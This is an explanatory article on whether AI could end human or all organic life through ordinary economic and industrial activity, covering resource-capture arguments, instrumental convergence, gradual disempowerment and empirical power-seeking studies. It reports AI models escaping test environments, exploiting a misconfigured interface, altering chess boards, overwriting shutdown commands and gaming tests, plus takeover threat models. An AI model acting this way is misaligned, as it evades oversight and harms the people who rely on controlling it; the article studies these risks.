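# Could artificial intelligence end all organic life by ordinary means, without a dramatic catastrophe?

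## What the question asks

Most accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life involve a weapon, an attack or a machine that sets out to kill. A smaller body of writing describes how AI could end human life, or all organic life on Earth, as a by-product of ordinary activity such as building, mining, generating power and replacing workers. The writers who discuss this possibility disagree about how likely it is and what would cause it. They also disagree, often without noticing, about exactly what would end.

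The wider subject reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

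Earlier warnings of the same kind had spread much less widely. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's larger audience largely to timing. By September most Americans already opposed having a data centre (a warehouse of computers that run AI) near them, and 77% of respondents in one survey worried about rising electricity prices. Lichtenberg also points out that the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than the people who warned before him.

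Nearly all the scenarios in the press at the time were dramatic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed biological and chemical weapons, a cyberattack large enough to cripple infrastructure, and a rogue system that copies itself and resists shutdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gave much the same list. Neither article described people dying because solar farms had replaced wheat fields. Six weeks later, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* covered a slow version, an idea that was by then at least eight years old.

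Four terms recur throughout the debate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, defines an AI agent as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent might write and run software or place orders. Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of them, far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one yet. AI is misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from what its makers intended, and cases have already occurred. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems gain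 effectively all power over the world.

### Four outcomes

Talk of AI "ending life" runs together four outcomes of increasing severity.

1. Humans lose control. People are alive, perhaps even comfortable, but they no longer decide what happens. In a scenario from Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, politicians promise to follow their AI advisers, some countries then let AI systems hold office, and human voters become a minority.
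2. Humans die out. Later in the same scenario, farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, and people starve.
3. Most complex life dies out. Machine industry spreads over land and sea, or heats the planet, until the forests, fish, insects and mammals are gone. Bacteria carry on.
4. The Earth becomes sterile. The surface grows so hot, for so long, that the heat works its way down and kills even the microbes deep in the crust.

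Even loss of control, the mildest of these, is a demanding condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that.

A cause that is enough to produce one outcome may be far from enough to produce the next. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that scenarios in which nobody can regain control will not always lead to extinction, and gives the "complete marginalization of humanity" as one alternative. In a statement quoted by Axios, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence it builds without more robust alignment, and that "most people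 could die" if this happens. He describes the deaths as possible rather than expected, and as the deaths of most people rather than everyone.

Critch and Tsimerman count the killing of all or almost all humans as omnicide. The difference between "all" and "almost all" matters because if a few thousand people survived in scattered places, the species might recover. Human extinction requires the last of them to die as well.

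The step from human extinction to the end of all life is larger still. If solar panels replaced the world's farms, people would starve, but weeds and beetles would survive between the panels. A virus tailored to human cells would leave nearly all other species alive. Even if every plant and animal died, microbes that live without sunlight in rock far below the surface would remain. Sterilisation would entail the other three outcomes, but any of those could happen without it. Even an excellent argument that people will lose control of the economy therefore gives little reason to expect life in the deep crust to die out.

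### What makes a route mundane

A route to extinction is mundane if nobody intends to kill, no single event causes the deaths, and the harm is a by-product of activity with another purpose.

Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy first divides AI-driven omnicides by whether anyone intended to kill. It sorts the intentional cases by whether states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself held the intent. The rest are unintentional, and the story they use to illustrate this category is very ordinary. Companies hand their correspondence to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Robots become household help, then legal persons in some countries, then in 2030 a unionised workforce that soon makes and buys most of the world's goods. Stock prices stop tracking human prosperity because robots now trade mostly with robots. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than solar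 panels, and pollution that harms people but not machines builds up. Most of the remaining humans die within a few years of the end of agriculture.

Even in this story, some of the hungry turn to violent protest, and the machines kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman consider only outcomes in which something kills people, so they leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which would be the most mundane route of all.

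The older thought experiments raise a similar problem about intent. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Without any malice, such a system might eliminate people so that they could not switch it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, a critical article, quotes proponents' claim that humans "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". But a system that kills people to avoid being switched off has a plan to kill, whatever its further purpose, so that part of the story is not mundane. A variant that goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky fits the definition better. In it, an AI assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers,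 takes the Earth's resources to build computers for the job.

### Boring apocalypses and accumulating risks

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) introduced the name "boring apocalypses" for this general idea in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They argued that research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) focused too much on single spectacular events, such as a nuclear war or the arrival of a hostile superintelligence. They said the world might also collapse more slowly, through interacting processes that would not look catastrophic individually.

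From the study of disasters they took a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness that makes human systems likely to fail, and exposure is the point of contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard, but it becomes a risk only where buildings or institutions stand in an earthquake zone (exposure) and would fail under shaking of that strength (vulnerability). Because the three terms multiply, a modest hazard can be enough when vulnerability and exposure are large. This leads to the central claim of Liu and colleagues, that a hazard big enough to finish humanity by itself is sufficient for extinction but not necessary. They concede that something still has to start the process, though it may be a run of small events that pass unnoticed.

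The scheme fits the solar-panel story well. The hazard is little more than the financial return on panels compared with the return on wheat. People are vulnerable because they need to eat every day, and they are exposed because their food grows on land that machines can use. Liu and colleagues argued that an AI system need not surpass humans to be dangerous. Unemployment from automation, automated cyberattacks and computer-made propaganda do not directly cause a catastrophe, but they could weaken the cooperation needed to deal with other dangers.

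The scheme has two weaknesses. The formula sorts causes but doesn't measure them, since there is no unit of vulnerability. And the historical support comes from past civilisations, some of which declined slowly through many interacting causes, but their collapses left many people alive. Liu and colleagues also give a reason not to assume that human extinction would lead to the end of all life. They list the need for steady food, water, air and light among human vulnerabilities, and add that humans may be more vulnerable in this respect than tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive drying and freezing. Under the formula, a tardigrade's lower vulnerability makes the risk from the same hazard much smaller.

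Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction for AI. Under her "decisive hypothesis", a superintelligence causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline through an abrupt, large-scale event. Under her "accumulative hypothesis", smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public argument almost impossible, and criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Not everyone would accept this as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, takes such a catastrophe to be by nature a single decisive event.

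Accumulative risk and the mundane route only partly overlap. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario also includes small laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens, which are weapons rather than ordinary means. The mundane route could also be fast. Factories that machines build and run might spread across the planet within years, without being meant to kill anyone, and the result would be as abrupt as a war.

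### What estimates of "doom" measure

AI researchers often express their worry as p(doom), the probability of doom. Some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, Axios explained in September, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The more technical term "existential" is no narrower. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to a threat to humanity's existence, humanity's lasting disempowerment, and a collapse too severe for recovery.

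This makes the published figures hard to compare. Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade is for the death of all humans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which doesn't specify an outcome. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, puts doom by 2100 at 70–80%, but Wilbin's summary of an interview with him uses "doom" to mean the destruction of much of what humanity values. Duvenaud's figure is about seven times Hubinger's, but the two cover different events and periods. Even one person's figures can differ. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, giving 10% for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years and, elsewhere, more than 50% for "the existential threat".

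Some writers define the outcome more carefully. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says near the start that he will use "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast losses of a stated size, from a thousand deaths up to the death of 10% of the world's population. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The forecasts of smaller losses can at least be checked against events. But even the largest of these losses would leave more than seven billion people alive, which is far short of extinction.

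None of these numbers concerns the end of all organic life. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh quotes as broader than her own, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under a literal reading of that phrase, the death of every living cell might not count as extinction if thinking machines remained.

### Four positions

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, hold that a superintelligence indifferent to people would take the energy and matter that life needs and wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations", as quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). Those who warn of gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, hold that an automated economy would stop supporting people even if every AI system did as its operators wished.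 Proponents of substrate-needs convergence go further and hold that any self-sustaining population of machines, whatever its goals, would reshape the Earth to suit machines until organic life could no longer survive. The opposing view is that extinction is very hard to bring about, a question that researchers at the policy institute RAND examined scenario by scenario.

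## The view that an indifferent superintelligence would use up what life needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, have made the best-known case that a superintelligence would end life without hostility towards it. The philosopher Émile Torres and AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run by specialists and volunteers, have extended the case from people to all living things. The argument is as follows.

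1. Almost any goal goes better with more energy and matter.
2. Living things consist of matter and stored energy, and they need a steady supply of both.
3. A superintelligence whose goals give no weight to life will take energy and matter wherever the gain exceeds the cost.
4. Living things therefore lose what they need and die, although nothing set out to kill them.

The argument also assumes that people could not stop such a system. Bensinger and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to chess, where no human can now beat a good program. They compare humanity to crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders neither hate nor notice.

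Bensinger and colleagues call a system's behaviour goal-oriented if the system persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. A system can have a goal in this sense without feeling anything, as a chess program does on a small scale.

### Why almost any goal calls for more resources

The support for the first premise comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", and he used a chess-playing robot as his example. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he worked through what such a robot would do if it were powerful enough and its designers were careless. It would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while switched off. It would try to break into other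 machines, because more computers would let it play better. It would also try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because these help with nearly every goal, and it would have no built-in concern for whoever had them before.

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as most people pursue money. Bostrom holds that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes his formulation.

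Goals that seem compatible can still conflict over resources. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to take the other's energy. Similarly, if resources might run short, an AI whose goal is to prove theorems has a reason to take what people need to eat and breathe, and people have a reason to take what the AI needs.

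Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's goals could be satisfied with a modest amount of energy. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they grant that many preferences have a limit, just as a diver with enough oxygen stops wanting more. But they argue that an AI with a hundred preferences would have a use for everything left over if even one had no limit, and they expect the messy goals that training produces to include at least one like that. Even an AI devoted only to painting one car red could use more energy to check that the car was red and to defend it against anyone who might paint it blue.

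The reply shows that extra resources would nearly always have some use. Whether the AI would take them depends on its other goals. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, but also firmly preferred to leave forests alone, would get its energy elsewhere. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that the AI gives life no weight at all.

### Soares's answer, step by step

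Soares makes the case most directly in a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?* He asks why a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that came from Earth. Sentient life includes every creature able to feel but not plants or bacteria, so it is a narrower category than all organic life. The post answers several objections, and some of the answers are much more mundane than others.

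Soares first argues that an AI could burn living things for fuel. Animals eat plants and other animals for the energy stored in their tissue, and an AI could use that energy to do whatever it was doing faster. He says speed would matter because the universe is expanding, and a slightly earlier start would let the AI's probes reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. Burning forests for this purpose would be about as mundane as logging, since a logger fells trees for timber and has no interest in their deaths. Burning people would be much less mundane, because they would run away or fight, and an AI that had to hunt them down would need a plan for killing them.

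The next objection is that the Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe, so an AI might leave it alone and mine asteroids. Soares answers that the AI would also want the Sun. A Dyson sphere is a shell or dense swarm of collectors around a star that captures nearly all of its light. Only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, according to Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. A full sphere would still block that light unless its builders left a gap.

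Soares writes that the living world would then freeze. That depends on where the collectors send their waste heat, because a shell that absorbs the Sun's output must eventually radiate nearly all of it as infrared, and some of that could warm the Earth. Yudkowsky's description of light "transformed to infrared" allows for this. Plants cannot live on that kind of infrared, so the food supply would fail whether or not the Earth froze. Of all the steps in the post, this one best fits the definition of a mundane route, because the builders want electricity and the deaths are a side effect of blocking sunlight. It is ordinary only in that sense, though, since nobody has built anything remotely like such a shell.

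Soares argues that an AI could take both the Sun and the Earth, in reply to the suggestion that it might take the Sun and leave the Earth alone. However much more the Sun offers, an indifferent system would still have reason to use up the living world if that yields more energy than it takes to collect. Yudkowsky and Soares later made the same point with chimpanzees. People have plenty of other land, and many care about chimpanzees, yet both chimpanzee species are endangered because people also want the timber and the land where chimpanzees live.

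The post's central argument, that a big universe gives an indifferent AI no reason to leave small things alone, holds as far as it goes. But by Soares's own criterion, an AI might still leave some life alone. Microbes live thinly scattered through rock kilometres down, and digging them up for fuel would almost certainly take more energy than they contain, so an AI would leave them where they are unless it wanted the rock.

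Soares adds that a superintelligence would have a motive to kill people because they could build another one, which might be a real rival to it. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching all of them forever. Like killing people to avoid being switched off, this is not mundane, and the motive applies only to people, since other organisms could not build a competitor.

In the last exchange, the imagined objector says that humans don't kill all the cows. Soares answers that people keep cows because nobody yet knows how to turn the same matter into something more useful, and that cow numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow meat cheaply. Horse numbers collapsed after the car arrived, and the horses that remain are alive largely because some people are fond of them. He concludes that an AI would keep people only if it cared about them, and that nobody knows how to make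 it care.

The horse comparison is the most ordinary example in the post, since no one waged war on horses. Their numbers fell but stopped well short of extinction, for the reason Soares gives. Most of the remaining dispute is about how much an AI would have to care about people to spare them. Paul Christiano replied under the post that sparing people would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for it could be enough.

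Bensinger and colleagues list a cause that Soares's post leaves out, which they call infrastructure proliferation. Machines that build more machines could multiply so fast that their waste products and heat made the Earth uninhabitable "within a few months". This would kill people even if the AI had no use for human bodies and did not fear human rivals. It would require a great deal of industry in one place, but not a Dyson sphere.

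### How much energy is in living things

To support the fuel step, Soares says that burning the living matter on a square metre of the Earth's surface gives about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there in a day. He warns that he is quoting the figure from memory and hasn't redone the calculation in years.

The standard estimate of the Earth's total biomass is about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. Dry plant matter is roughly half carbon and releases 18 to 20 million joules per kilogram when it burns, which comes to a little under 40 million joules for each kilogram of carbon. Multiplying the two gives the total:

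5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 4 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 2 × 10²² joules

Averaged over day and night and over the whole globe, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Its surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

240 W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² × 86,400 s ≈ 1 × 10²² joules per day

If every living thing on Earth were dried and burned, the energy released would equal what the planet absorbs from the Sun in about two days. The ratio of that energy to a day's absorbed sunlight is therefore about two to one, and the ten to one that Soares remembered is about five times too high for the globe. His figure is close for land, which holds most of the biomass on less than a third of the surface and where the average ratio is around seven to one. A dense tropical forest holds about a month's worth of sunlight.

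Burning all living things would give an AI energy only once, while sunlight arrives every day. If the AI already collected all the sunlight falling on the Earth, burning everything alive would add the equivalent of two more days of sunlight, or about half of one per cent of a year's supply. A full Dyson sphere, which would capture the Sun's entire output, would collect the same energy in roughly 50 millionths of a second. Eight billion human bodies contain less energy than the Earth absorbs in a minute. Fuel is therefore a weak reason for an AI to kill people, despite the famous line that they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

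The motive to burn living things for energy would be stronger early on, because the fuel would meet less of the machines' needs as they grew. Humanity uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, and the living world holds enough energy to meet that demand for more than thirty years. For a machine economy no bigger than today's human one, forests might be well worth burning, much as they were for early industry.

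None of this refutes Soares's argument, which requires only that an AI gain more from living things than it uses to collect them. But it does make the space and light that living things use more important to the argument than their bodies. Within days or weeks, a solar panel on a square metre of farmland produces more energy than a single harvest of the crop would yield, and it continues to produce energy after that. If resource capture ends life, it will therefore probably do so by taking habitat.

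### Why nature would not recover

AISafety.info's *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?* argues that an AI that had displaced humanity would go on using the sunlight and atoms that other life needs, and would use them far more effectively than any plant. After a nuclear war, by contrast, the fallout would decay and whatever survived would still have sunlight, water and soil, so trees would eventually grow through the roads. Many people who think about human extinction take some comfort in the idea that nature would return. plex (2024), the forum user who reposted the text, thought readers were wrongly applying to AI an idea that holds for other kinds of disaster.

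The site makes the same reply about human survivors. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* grants that people in remote places might live through an attack with nuclear or biological weapons, and that an AI might not bother to hunt them. But they would still have to live beside an industrial system that kept doubling in size. That system might cover the Earth's surface with data centres and scorch it with waste heat, or chill the surroundings to near absolute zero so that computers ran more efficiently. Because these changes would affect the whole planet, living somewhere remote would not protect the survivors.

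Human history gives this view some support. According to AISafety.info, people already directly influence nearly 90% of plant growth on land and 80% of the world's tree cover. Most of those plants are still alive because people use them for food, animal feed or building material. Machines that ran on electricity would have no such reason to grow crops.

Torres (2022) drew the broadest conclusion in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, arguing that the reasons for expecting human extinction are equally reasons for expecting the loss of the whole biosphere, and that superintelligence is therefore fundamentally an environmental risk. Torres compared it to climate change, an unintended result of many people burning fuel for other purposes, and wanted a protest movement against advanced AI modeled on the climate activist group Extinction Rebellion. In one of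 Torres's examples, much like Minsky's, an AI told to cure cancer turns the planet into cancer laboratories. Another example involves deliberate killing. An AI told to bring about world peace launches every nuclear weapon so that nobody is left to fight.

"The same arguments" is too strong. The motives of preventing a rival and removing anyone who might switch the AI off apply only to people. Only the argument about taking energy and matter also applies to other species, and for that to kill the microbes in deep rock, the AI would have to take the rock itself. AISafety.info notes that millions of tonnes of material lie beneath each square metre of the surface, and describes machines that strip-mine the whole planet and launch it into space to build collectors around the Sun. That would certainly sterilise the Earth, but it is less ordinary than anything else described in this literature.

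The claim that nature cannot recover holds only if the machines can keep themselves going without people and keep expanding, or at least keep everything they have taken. If the machine economy broke down a decade after the last human died, the surviving plants would spread again. AISafety.info acknowledges some exceptions, including an AI that values nature for its own sake although its goals are bad for people, and extreme cases of human misuse in which no AI with goals of its own remains.

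### Whether AI systems would be maximisers

Most of the argument so far is about an AI that takes every opportunity to get more of what it aims at. Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that useful AI systems must behave this way.

Grace starts with the utility maximiser, a precise concept from economics. A utility maximiser assigns a number to each possible outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected number. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that might help, potentially every resource in the universe. But no physical system can do the required calculations in full, so every real agent falls short of the ideal. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards a goal without being maximisers. They form a spectrum with a thermostat at one end, a thermostat that also opens the windows further along, and, much further along, a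 system that would buy up research firms and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

A system near the simple end can be very useful. Grace imagines a household robot that tidies the house reliably by following a huge number of rules of the form "if you are in the hallway, move north". It doesn't search for new ways to make houses tidy, so it will never discover that it could tidy better by taking over the electricity grid. Grace thinks companies would often prefer such systems. If maximisers tend to cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller problems for the customers who buy them. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the firm succeed in ways nobody foresaw.

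An AI's reasons to acquire resources also depend on how far ahead its goals extend. Someone who only wants to win the timed chess game they are playing has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better chess computers. Similarly, an AI whose goals concern only this week has little use for a Dyson sphere, which would take far longer to build.

Omohundro argued that even a system that starts with inconsistent preferences will become a maximiser. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles and waste fuel, and others can charge it for each leg of the trip. A system able to rewrite itself would detect the loss and repair its preferences, and fully repaired preferences behave like a utility function. Grace accepts that there is some pressure to make such repairs but questions where it leads. In her example, a system prefers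 apples to bananas, rates bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It detects a conflict about oranges and lowers them to the level of pears, but its preferences still form a circle. She concedes that repairs usually help more than this one does, and says that the strength of the pressure is an empirical question nobody has answered.

Yudkowsky answers by pointing to how companies train AI. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In one security test, o1 had to break into some software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start a fresh copy of the software with an instruction to print the string. OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do that, but had rewarded chains of reasoning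 that solved hard problems. Yudkowsky argues that such rewards teach a model to check for errors, back up and try another way. In his view, an AI without those habits will not cure cancer, so a company that builds one will keep building new models. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and train a replacement.

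He and Soares also doubt that restraint would last. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* argues that a lazy person who could easily create a tireless servant would probably do so, since that is the least work in the long run. A lazy AI might likewise build an AI that isn't lazy. A related page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, draws the opposite conclusion from Grace about commercial incentives, arguing that users don't want an AI that gives up on their requests.

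Both sides describe real commercial pressures, since customers want an AI that keeps trying but also stays within the job. The o1 episode fits that mixture. The model was very resourceful about getting the string, but there is no sign that it then looked for more computers to be surer of its answer. Yudkowsky's example shows persistence within a task, not an unlimited drive to acquire resources. His argument about the number of systems is better. If many companies build many superintelligences, one maximiser might be enough for resource capture, provided that the others fail to stop it.

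The philosopher Thorstad argues that the thesis of instrumental convergence itself conflates the claim that resources would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the usual examples of training gone wrong don't support this. A simple game-playing program that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open is weak evidence about a system that can explain why that is a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every human tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

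That last test is weak evidence because, as Bensinger and colleagues had already observed, an AI can answer an ethics question as its makers wish without having human values. But the resource argument does have the logical gap, and its defenders fill it by assuming total indifference, which doesn't follow from instrumental convergence.

More formal work gives the argument partial support. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concluded that the thesis that agents would seek power whatever their goals contains some truth but may predict little, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without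 knowing its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence that nobody can stop falls under that exception, so his result supports the argument more strongly for such a system than for any that can be observed today.

### What current systems do

Experiments on current models give mixed evidence, and few measure anything like taking resources. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly measured power-seeking as a tendency to escape human control or to win by illegitimate means. In one experiment, models playing a much stronger chess program sometimes altered the board, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models solving a series of math problems sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down. Both behaviors are consistent, on a very small scale,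 with what Omohundro predicted a chess robot would do.

In a more direct test, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven leading models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them a total of 2,800 routine maintenance tasks. The models could complete each task without extra power, but acquiring it would look useful. A model asked to set up secure logins, for example, might also add its own key to keep access. Diverting computing capacity from other programs counted as acquiring resources. Some versions of the test also threatened the model with termination if it passed too few tasks. After correcting their automated judges against human ratings, Azarm and colleagues estimated that the rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5% across the models. The judges caught every case in which models were openly prompted to seek power, so the low rates are unlikely to come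 from insensitive judges. Gaming the tests and resisting changes to their goals were more pronounced problems in these models than seeking power.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests whether training on hard problems steadily strengthens a language model's tendency to seek power. It compares versions of OLMo-3, an openly published model, saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning (training by reward, here for answers that a program can check). The rate of behaviour such as self-preservation, deception and acquiring resources rose from 25.0% to 46.1% early in the training, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger version of the model, it fell from about 36% to 22% over the training. These results cover one family of models and one training method, but they go against the simple prediction that more reward training means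 more power-seeking.

Low rates of misconduct in the laboratory don't guarantee good conduct outside it. When the models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, they gained access to computers, which are a resource in Omohundro's sense.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues would not be much reassured by the low rates. Bensinger and colleagues argue that a system with no real chance of taking over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that has that chance, and that you learn little about how someone would govern a country by watching them play a board game. This is a fair warning about the limits of the tests. It also means that no result from a weak system could count strongly against their view, so the view rests mainly on theory.

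*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that some unintended preferences in AI systems may take little to satisfy. If a model turns out to want a high score from its grader, for instance, developers could give it one, as long as nobody had caught it behaving dangerously. A satisfied system would have less to gain from taking over. The proposal assumes that AI goals can have limits, as Grace would expect. But it also warns that there is still a high risk that such systems will take control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity.

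## The view that an automated economy would stop supporting people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation, and perhaps die out, even if every AI system did what its operators asked. Unlike the argument from resource capture, this argument does not require an AI with goals of its own. Companies, governments and individuals would replace people with machines because the machines were cheaper or better at the job. Each replacement would slightly weaken the reason institutions have to look after people.

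### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They rate modern economies, states and cultures as fairly well aligned, for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, so one that fails to keep its people fed and willing to work eventually breaks down. They think this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

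Governments have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide even while they depended on people to farm, fight and keep records. That dependence set some limit on how many people they could neglect or kill, and AI could remove that limit.

### The economy

In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because they do useful work. If machines did the work, wages would stop, and most people would lose their influence over what the economy produces.

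Earlier machines didn't have this effect because they took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in expecting AI to compete with people at nearly every mental task, which would leave displaced workers with no harder job to move into.

Firms that required human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computers it runs on. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Once a job looks likely to disappear, few young people will train for it, which gives employers even more reason to automate it.

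Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, through investments or a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and shelter in an economy that looks prosperous. Machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and supply chains for human goods shut down for lack of paying customers. Entertainment might stay cheap because machine thinking would be plentiful, but food would still depend on scarce farmland.

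Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison better fits the milder outcome, in which people lose influence but are still fed. Farmers feed cattle in order to sell them, and there would be no such reason to feed people in a machine economy.

### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, staff and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of what states do for people to that need. Public schools, for example, produced workers and recruits. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in education, and after two generations both countries were democracies. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose little revenue by letting its citizens become ill or ignorant.

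Repression would also become easier. Even a dictator relies on police and soldiers who may refuse to fire on a crowd, particularly if they have relatives in it. Automated forces would not refuse, and AI surveillance could help the state prevent protests. If AI systems drafted the laws, the laws might become so complex that nobody could use them without an AI's help.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin that mass unemployment could provoke repression. Most people today are too busy to block roads all day. He expects that if 30% or 40% of them had nothing else to do, governments would find ordinary civil disobedience intolerable and restrict it. Governments would also no longer need to let people move freely for work. He also thinks citizens would have less reason to defend one another's rights, because if everyone lived on payments from a fixed fund, one person's gain would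 be another's loss. He grants that people might together persuade the government to enlarge the fund.

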